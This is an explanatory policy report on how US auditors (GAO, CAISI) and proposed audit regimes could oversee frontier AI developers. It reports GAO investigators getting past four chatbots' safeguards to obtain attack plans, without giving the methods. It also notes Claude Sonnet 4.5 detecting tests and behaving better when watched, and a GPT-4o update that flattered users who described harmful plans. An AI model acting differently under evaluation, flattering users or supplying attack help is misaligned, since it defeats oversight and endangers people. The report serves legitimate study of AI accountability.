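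GAO's subpoena power does not by itself give it the right to see AI developers' files. Unless a statute grants that right, GAO must get it through a contract or with the company's consent.

Several developers have contracts with the Pentagon. Anthropic had a $200 million deal in August 2025 to develop specialised models for government use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. The two sides later fell out over limits on how the military could use the models, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI has signed a contract to provide AI on classified systems, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

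The terms of these deals are hard to check from outside. In March 2026 six Democratic senators wrote to six AI companies to ask what rules govern the department's access to their technology, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Colleagues Press For Answers On AI Companies’ Engagements With DOD* (2026). Gillibrand sits on the Armed Services Committee, so her need to ask suggests that the terms are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether GAO has access to a company's records, because that depends on the type of agreement, whether one of the exemptions for prototype deals applied, and whether an official waived the audit clause.

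If a $200 million agreement includes the usual clause, which opens records that directly pertain to the contract, GAO could see what the company delivered, what it charged and how it tested the delivered model. If the company adapted its general model for the military, GAO could also see records of that work. Records of how the company trained the general model, which it also sells to millions of other customers, look more like the research spending records that the Supreme Court ruled GAO could not examine in the Merck case.

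GAO's lawyers could respond that Merck was a dispute about costs, while the safety of the general model bears directly on whether the Pentagon got what it paid for. That argument is fairly strong for safety test results and weaker for training methods, and a court would have to settle it. GAO can avoid the question by auditing the Pentagon instead and asking what its officials knew about the model when they bought it.

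| What auditors want to examine | What GAO can rely on | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
| An agency's own use of AI | Its right to agency records | Records that fall under the law's three exceptions |
| A model that an agency buys | Agency records, and the contract's audit clause if there is one | The developer's other research |
| Government tests of an unreleased model | Agency records | Anything the developer did not give the testers |
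| A chatbot on public sale | An ordinary user account | Anything inside the company |
| A private training run | The developer's consent | Everything |

### Audits of agencies that use AI

Auditors already have plenty to examine in the first row of the table. GAO found in July 2025 that the number of AI uses reported by 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

On 14 October 2026, GAO published an audit of the Pentagon office in charge of what the department calls responsible AI. By February the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts for this work, according to Military Times (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 efforts planned in the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy were still incomplete.

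GAO also found that the council meant to coordinate this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors that during the gap they had run into difficulties that closer cooperation could have eased. The council has since resumed meeting but has no charter, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

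GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the office's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both, but the office's own officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being restructured. GAO also urged Congress to order the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations, such as defining which organisations are responsible for what in its AI work.

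This audit was straightforward because the Pentagon had written the standard itself, as 64 commitments. Because the auditors checked only those commitments, they examined the Pentagon's preparations for buying AI and not the models themselves, which limits what the audit can show about frontier AI. An office could meet all 64 commitments and still buy an unreliable model, or meet none and buy a reliable one by luck.

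### Asking the developers

GAO first tried to examine the developers themselves in a technology assessment published in October 2024. Its staff interviewed several leading companies, chosen partly because they had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. They also read white papers and model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models.

GAO's report gives a useful account of how developers said they worked. They reported running benchmark tests, hiring people to attack their own models and checking training data for private information. But the companies gave GAO no detailed information about their training data beyond what they had already published, and GAO had no power to make them provide more. Many said only that the data came from the public internet.

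GAO had no way to check whether developers monitor use of their models after release, so its full study accurately reports only that they "state that they monitor use."

### The covert chatbot test

GAO next examined the developers after Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked it to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools to threaten national security or damage the economy. This time, GAO's investigators opened accounts and posed as ordinary users without the companies' knowledge, instead of asking the companies for information.

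The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, and testing took place in spring. GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It tested the versions available to consumers at the time (Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash), according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario in which an attacker wants to kill many people with a bomb, and the other two to one in which an attacker wants to cause economic harm by attacking the electrical grid. They tested each platform once.

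Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all at first refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards on all four, and each platform supplied usable attack information in under 12 hours of testing. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four suggested specific targets in major cities, and three suggested when to strike.

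GAO could not test the plans by carrying them out. Its staff visited sites, did their own research and consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander who confirmed that the explosives would detonate. The staff changed some checks for safety and left some instructions untested. GAO judged the plans "largely viable" but found mistakes. One proposed date did not match any scheduled event, some maps were wrong, and one plan did not account for high walls that would have hidden the target.

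When GAO released the report on 18 November 2026, it left out the prompts, the methods used to get round the safeguards, and which platform had produced which plan. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who oversaw the work, described a "rigorous internal debate" about publishing even this version, and said that staying silent would have been like "putting your head in the sand".

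The report makes no recommendations. GAO normally addresses them to an agency, but here it had reviewed four private products. It could have addressed one to Congress, as it often does, but Walsh told FedScoop that what to do next was "almost a society or a civilization question".

The method avoided most of the obstacles that GAO meets elsewhere. GAO did not need to send a demand letter. Hassan was a ranking member, but NOAA's objection to requests from ranking members did not matter here because GAO needed nothing from any agency.

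The drawback was that GAO could see only what a customer sees. After the tests, one company suspended an investigator's account and two others deleted parts of the chat histories. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the auditors could not tell whether a safeguard or a fault had caused the deletions. An auditor with access to the companies' logs could have found out quickly. GAO could establish what happened (the "condition" in Yellow Book terms) but little about why (the "cause").

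### The firms' replies

GAO sent the companies its findings for comment and printed their letters. None denied that its product had provided harmful information; their objections were about what conclusions the test could support. Anthropic wrote that it did not dispute that a determined tester could obtain such content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It also said it could not verify GAO's results and asked for enough detail to reproduce them.

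Anthropic's main complaint was that GAO had no baseline. To measure "uplift", or how much a tool adds to what a person could do without it, researchers would give the same task to two similar groups, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine, and compare the results. GAO did not do this. It conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.

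That reply is awkward because the report does make a claim about speed. GAO wrote that the details in the plans "were not novel" and that many were available on the internet, but that the chatbots had completed in hours plans that could have taken weeks or months (CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes the passage). GAO measured the hours, but the weeks and months are its auditors' judgement of how long an attacker would otherwise need, which a sceptic can reasonably discount.

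According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support a comparison between platforms. Four tests are too few to estimate closely how often the safeguards fail. A skilled tester who beat such safeguards only half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding in all four tests, and one who beat them 80 per cent of the time would have about a 41 per cent chance. The safeguards probably fail more than rarely, but the tests cannot show whether they fail usually or always. A single success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, which was GAO's central finding.

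OpenAI objected that the report did not always distinguish ChatGPT's contribution from that of the investigators, who had also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. GAO replied that it had described its method and that ChatGPT had ultimately supplied information that could be used in an attack. OpenAI's point matters more for the reaction to the report than for the report itself. Senator Hassan said that a terrorist could log on and leave with a "concrete playbook" in under 12 hours. GAO had said only that its own investigators could do so, and that the time would vary with the topic and the user's experience.

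OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had mostly behaved well. Walsh recalled one company, evidently OpenAI, dividing more than 300 exchanges into roughly equal thirds: harmless answers, refusals, and attempts to steer the user towards something safer. OpenAI found three responses that fell short of its own policies. That is a good record for how the product treats its users, but a poor measure of security, because an attacker can keep asking and needs only the few answers that get through. Walsh replied that the investigators got the information they were after.

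All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO did not check these results, and a replay mainly tests whether the old requests still work. A real attacker would try a different approach after a refusal, as GAO's investigators had done. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said GAO had used paid American accounts, which it moderates differently because it considers them less risky than free or foreign ones.

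The objection about older models is correct, and the problem is hard to avoid. GAO took about half a year to get from testing to publication, which is fast by its standards, and the companies had newer models by then. GAO could reduce the problem without any new legal power by repeating the test every year, as it does its reviews of NASA's projects, and including a baseline next time.

### CAISI's testing agreements

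Some government officials test models before release. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let it test their models before and after launch. That November, it published its first evaluation, conducted jointly with its British counterpart, of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, they found, among other things, that people who tried to get round the model's safeguards could obtain "answers that should have been prevented".

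Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions of their models with reduced safeguards so that its staff could test the models' underlying capabilities. That is far better access than GAO's investigators had. But The Next Web notes that the agreements have no basis in statute. A company can withdraw at any time, and CAISI cannot subpoena records or delay a release.

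The early agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI published some results anyway until June 2026, when White House officials told it to stop while they put a new executive order into effect. They also told it to take down its announcement of the three new agreements, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

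Some findings about Chinese models are public. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites two from 2026. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. CAISI can test the leading Chinese models without their developers' consent because anyone can download them.

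CAISI has also become less independent of the White House. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes an office with no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director was forced out in April within days of starting, and the next one resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI.

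### The early-access framework

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, led to CAISI's silence. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects secret government networks, uses the classified process to decide which models are covered.

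Access is available for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but public release may come later. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually helpful for making a biological weapon but ordinary at hacking could fall outside it.

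The order cites no specific statute as the basis for the framework, provides no new money and gives nobody a right to enforce it. Under its terms, it cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing of new models. The Congressional Research Service warned that the framework could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a stronger tool, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after private negotiations. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic agreed, among other things, to coordinate with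 the government on future models. Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The Center for American Progress calls the combined result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". An unnamed White House official, however, told Politico that the Anthropic order was a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Both descriptions could be fair, because a developer that had watched a rival lose its main product overnight would be reluctant to decline an invitation, whatever the government intended.

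Outsiders cannot judge how the framework works because the administration has not published it. Officials finished it by early August and told a handful of companies that it would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Some in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review, or even that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

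The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the freedom of information law. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

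### Why GAO could audit the framework

GAO has a much better claim to these records than a member of the public. The framework is voluntary for the companies, but it is a government activity, run by civil servants and intelligence officers whom Congress pays. GAO may therefore evaluate it, whether or not any statute mentions it. GAO audited DOGE, which was also created by executive order, on the same basis.

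An office can use freedom of information exemptions to withhold records from a non-profit, but those exemptions do not protect it from a GAO lawsuit unless the President or the budget director certifies the records. The confidentiality that the order promises to developers would not be enough by itself to block a lawsuit either, because the access law makes an exception only for records shielded by another statute, and an executive order or a nondisclosure agreement is not a statute.

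Auditors could count how many models developers had submitted and how long each review took. They could compare how officials had treated different companies, which matters because the government has been in court with one of them. They could also ask how officials chose the trusted partners, where the money came from, and whether the agencies protect the models and test results from theft. In August, five senators asked the administration for the standards and legal authorities behind its decisions, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). GAO could examine the records behind any answer they receive.

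The standard for such an audit would be the framework, along with the order's deadlines and limits. The framework is secret, which is an unusual difficulty. GAO could give Congress a full report and publish a shorter one, but the public would be unable to check part of the comparison.

The NSA's role is a bigger obstacle. If the President designated the hacking benchmark as a foreign intelligence or counterintelligence activity, GAO could not sue for its records. The cyber director's office is part of the White House, and a lawsuit against it would revive the arguments that defeated GAO in *Walker v. Cheney*. Treasury and Commerce are in theory easier to audit, although GAO's leaders named Commerce in May as one of the departments that had obstructed them most. Commerce's own inspector general could also audit CAISI and the export-control decision, and could probably subpoena Anthropic's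 records of its dealings with the department.

From January 2027, GAO is more likely to be asked for such an audit. Incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and GAO must act when a committee with jurisdiction asks. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI safety.

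Even a complete audit of the framework would show nothing about a developer beyond the models and test results it chose to submit and whatever agency staff found themselves. A company could train a more capable model and use it internally for months without releasing it. It would have no obligation to submit that model for review, and GAO would find no record of it in any agency's files.

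## Proposed audits of frontier AI developers, judged by access, timing and enforcement

Auditors working inside an AI company could examine a model that the company uses but never releases, and that no government agency has on file. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed design for audits of this kind. A bill in the US Congress would make outside audits compulsory for the largest developers. Six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has outlined a stricter law. The European Commission already has the legal power to evaluate models.

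### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to check developers' safety and security claims, and to compare developers' practices with the law, industry standards and their own policies. The auditors would look at the whole company, because a true finding about one part can mislead. If the railway's auditors tested only the best of the eleven lines and declared the whole network safe, they would make what the paper calls an abstraction error. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by testing a public chatbot while the company's staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards.

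The paper's four levels tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

Level 1, limited assurance, covers one system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors send requests to several versions of the model and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. They also read some internal documents and interview key staff. They might discover that the model can write working attack code, but they rely on what the company tells them for most other things. A Level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first examples.

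Level 2, moderate assurance, takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors see samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents, and figures on how the company divides its computing power between projects. They rerun some of the company's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers are using, and ask staff in several departments whether people follow the written rules. This should expose carelessness, or a company that reported only its favourable results. But the auditors still assume that nobody is deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

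A Level 3 (high assurance) audit lasts for years. Auditors may examine any system or decision, including the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and they review major decisions as the company makes them. They must be paid by somebody other than the company. They also account for the company's computing power to look for secret training runs. If a company's 100,000 chips could supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days and its records cover 190 million, 26 million are unexplained. A hidden run on 10,000 chips for 60 days would need only 14.4 million. The auditors therefore need very complete records to rule out such a run.

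Level 4, very high assurance, should hold up even against a company trying hard to cheat. Several separately chosen teams would inspect sites at short notice, read logs that nobody can secretly alter, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The idea comes from arms control and could be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that audits at levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year, though they call their cost estimates very uncertain. In January they judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible for now. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies.

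### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. The name stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bill's duties grow with the size of the developer, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter critical of the bill. A large developer would publish a framework explaining what it treats as a catastrophic risk, how it protects its weights and how it decides whether to release a model. Independent auditors would check every year that it followed the framework. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent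 on AI development in the previous 36 months, would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization".

The yearly auditors would check whether a company had kept its own rules, as in a compliance audit. The licensed verifiers would judge whether those rules, if followed, were good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when staff use a model inside the company, so a very large developer could not pass by writing itself easy rules. But the verifiers would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and there is no settled standard for that.

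A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted licensed verification, notes that the government could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable. The government would have less power over developers. The bill allows emergency restrictions when a catastrophic risk is imminent, but Fathom, which otherwise supports the bill, wants officials to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

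The sponsors narrowed their plan between June and July. Their earlier draft called for audits twice a year at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, by verifiers that CAISI would certify (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

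### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether those controls work as intended, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

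Under the Accord, the company chooses the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. Its four layers also do not require anyone to publish the results. The auditors check whether controls operate "as intended", so they judge the company against its own intentions.

At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). An auditor who started on 31 December would therefore wait up to a month for standards to audit against.

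### Amodei's outline

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and a rule that safety must keep pace with capability.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary, describes a proposed law that would cover only frontier companies. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model, began using one internally, or released one. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cyber and national security dangers and for loss of human control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Evaluators inside each company would have nearly the same access as employees, much as bank examiners do.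 A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.

The outline leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and gives CAISI as an example. Congress would have to make CAISI far more independent of the White House before outsiders could trust its decision to block one company's model and approve another's.

### The European Commission's power

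Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's answers to requests for information are not enough to judge whether it complies with the law. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, which means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and can demand access to the model through an API (the connection software uses to send it requests) or by deeper means, including access to its source code.

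The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The EU AI Act is the only one of the five designs in which a public body can already compel access to a private developer's model. But it mainly applies once a company has put a model on the European market, so a model used only by its developer's staff in California would largely escape it. The Commission is also a regulator, and its evaluations are closer to nuclear safety inspections than to audits for a legislature. The Act does not oblige it to publish its findings.

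| Design | Who appoints and pays | What the auditor examines | When | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | The company at lower levels; somebody else pays at level 3 | From one system up to the whole company | Weeks at level 1, continuous at level 4 | A lost or downgraded certificate |
| FRONTIER Act | The company; the largest must use licensed verifiers | Whether the company follows its framework and, for the largest, whether that is enough | Yearly, with ongoing checks on the largest | Emergency restrictions if catastrophe is imminent |
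| White House Accord | The company | Whether internal controls work as intended | No set frequency | A report to a board committee |
| Amodei's outline | A government agency or licensed outsiders; payment not settled | Dangerous abilities, plus most of what staff can see | From the start of training, and continuously | An agency can block training, use or release |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, with public money | The model, if necessary with its source code | Mostly after the model reaches the market | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |

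### Seeing the evidence

The argument for requiring audits assumes that auditors can see the evidence, understand it, and report while someone can still use their findings, and that those findings will be heeded. An audit that fails on any of these will do little good.

Developers already publish a great deal, but they choose what to publish. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Amodei wrote of Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Auditors are supposed to remove that choice, so they need to see material the company would prefer to keep private.

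CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with those redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

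The main objection is that audits could expose trade secrets and weaken security. A developer's methods are worth billions, auditors may also work for its rivals, and every extra person with access is another target for spies. METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak through evaluators who also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. As a precaution, METR's embedded team does not share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

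These dangers are real, but other industries manage similar ones. Companies planning a merger let selected outsiders read each other's secrets in isolated "clean rooms", and firms pay security testers to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues propose similar arrangements, such as having some auditors work only on the company's premises. These arrangements answer most of the objection at levels 1 and 2. They answer less of it at level 3, because a spy who recruited or hacked an auditor with access to the weights could do more damage than the problems the auditor was sent to find.

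A company can also use secrecy as an excuse. The same information may be both commercially valuable and relevant to a model's risks, and CNA reports that this has led to disputes between companies and evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors already qualify their opinions in this way. GAO did something similar when it told Congress that, because DOGE records were withheld, there was no assurance that the data was safe. The EU can go further and fine the company.

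### Understanding it

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of the METR team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice, and predicted that the six would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

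Krell is probably right that six people cannot cover the whole company, but they can still examine a few important claims thoroughly, provided they report what they did not cover. The shortage will be harder to manage across the industry. If all six Accord companies wanted teams of the same size, they would need 36 such people, and they have all promised to hire an auditor in the same month. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for each audit and subcontract parts to specialists in biology, security or company governance, which would use scarce skills more efficiently without adding to the number of people who have them.

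Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models and has said that private audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X. But a government agency would struggle too, because it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as private auditors, usually at lower pay.

Even skilled auditors can misread a model that recognises a test. In 2025, outside testers and Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often detect when it was being tested, and that it usually behaved exceptionally well once it had. It showed this awareness openly about 13 per cent of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some internal patterns associated with spotting fake situations, misbehaviour increased in some cases. The model still behaved at least as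 well as its predecessors, so its awareness of being tested explained only part of its good results.

A good score may show only that the model noticed the test, which is a serious objection to audits that rely on questioning a model from outside. It is also a reason to give auditors deeper access. The Anthropic researchers could measure the effect because they could alter the model's internal workings, which an outsider using an API cannot do. Auditors can also compare test results with records of real use, and can check matters that do not depend on the model's behaviour, such as whether managers overruled a safety team. A model that could hide its behaviour from all these methods would defeat both an audit and the company's own tests.

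### Reporting in time: OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI's 2025 releases are a good test of audit timing because one of them went wrong and the company later explained why. This example compares three hypothetical auditors. The yearly auditor collects evidence from January to March and publishes on 1 May. The release auditor gets three weeks with each new frontier model before launch. The resident auditor has continuous access to internal tests and discussions.

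| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | Yearly auditor's report | Release auditor | Resident auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Released o3-mini | 1 May 2025 | Before launch | Before launch |
| 27 February | Released GPT-4.5 | 1 May 2025 | Before launch | Before launch |
| 14 April | Released GPT-4.1 | 1 May 2026 | Possibly exempt | Before launch |
| 16 April | Released o3 and o4-mini | 1 May 2026 | Before launch | Before launch |
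| 25 April | Updated GPT-4o, then began to withdraw the update on 28 April | 1 May 2026 | Not covered | Possibly before launch |
| 19 July | Announced an unreleased model that solved olympiad problems at gold-medal level | 1 May 2026 | Not covered until release | During development |
| 7 August | Released GPT-5 | 1 May 2026 | Before launch | Before launch |
| 12 November | Released GPT-5.1 | 1 May 2026 | Before launch | Before launch |
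| 11 December | Released GPT-5.2 | 1 May 2026 | Before launch | Before launch |

The April update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans. OpenAI wrote afterwards that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update after its numerical tests and trials with users looked good.

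A resident auditor could have read the testers' doubts before 25 April. It is less certain that the auditor would have given a warning, since they might also have trusted the numbers. The release auditor would have had no reason to look, because GPT-4o was nearly a year old and OpenAI had only updated it. That auditor might not have seen GPT-4.1 either, since OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model and so published no safety report for it.

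The yearly auditor would have reported on GPT-5 almost nine months after its launch, by which time OpenAI had released several successors. The report would have come too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5, but it could still have shown why OpenAI's launch rules let good quantitative results outweigh testers' doubts. That finding would be useful for as long as the rules remained in force.

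Deep audits do not fit between releases this close together. Three weeks of work on GPT-5.2 before its release would have had to begin on 20 November, eight days after GPT-5.1 came out. A three-month audit at level 2 would have had to begin on 11 September, two months before GPT-5.1 came out, when GPT-5.2 might not yet have existed in a form worth auditing. The pace has not slowed since, with Google releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

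Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for changes in a model's settings. A certificate would lapse when the conditions behind it changed, so a company could not keep advertising an audit of a model it had since altered.

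Amodei's waiting period would help differently, by delaying a powerful model's use in AI development while people study it. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow a level 1 audit and perhaps a short level 2 audit. Anthropic's own trial of the idea lasts only 14 days.

### Being heeded

A finding under the Accord goes to a committee of the company's board. The directors can order changes, but they also answer to investors who may want the model released. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found that the federal task force announced after the signing had no stated role in enforcing the pledge, and that Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation. The FTC, whose chairman sits on the task force, could still enforce the pledge indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive customers about their practices. A company that publicly promised an audit and then misrepresented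 the result could face such action.

The FRONTIER Act separates the verifier from the official who imposes restrictions, so auditors avoid the trouble that comes with giving orders. But it reserves its strongest measures for an imminent catastrophe. By the time officials could prove that one was imminent, a dangerous model might already have users, or thieves might have copied its weights. Amodei's outline is stronger on this point because it would let regulators act before training or internal use.

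In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that the tests or the reports would constrain companies. He argues that companies could comply with a reporting rule insincerely, and says Anthropic already wrote a safety framework for California's law that is separate from the policy it actually follows. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could partly guard against this by judging whether a framework is adequate, but only if they examined the policy the company uses.

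Other critics think audits are irrelevant. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). An audit cannot settle whether to ban such AI, but if legislators chose a limit, it could show them whether a particular model met it.

### The case against mandatory audits

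Some opponents fear that the largest companies would capture the system. OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and its lobbyists back parts of the FRONTIER Act. Companies seldom lobby for rules that would hurt them badly. They could gain if the rules kept out competitors or gave their products official approval.

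Auditors could also be captured. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and evidence from India's pollution audits suggests that auditors judge more leniently when the company picks and pays them. Anthropic says it wants evaluators with no stake in the company and no financial dependence on it, but an evaluator can want to keep its access as much as it wants a fee. Brundage and colleagues called for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. None of the American designs has yet settled how all its auditors will be chosen and paid.

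Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan gives officials a kill switch over AI without explaining who would control the officials, Freedom Bunker reports. The US government has already cut off a company's newest models at short notice. A law could limit the risk of abuse by requiring published reasons, deadlines and an appeal to a court. The FRONTIER Act provides some review of its emergency restrictions, but an agency that used its power unfairly could still do great damage before a judge ruled.

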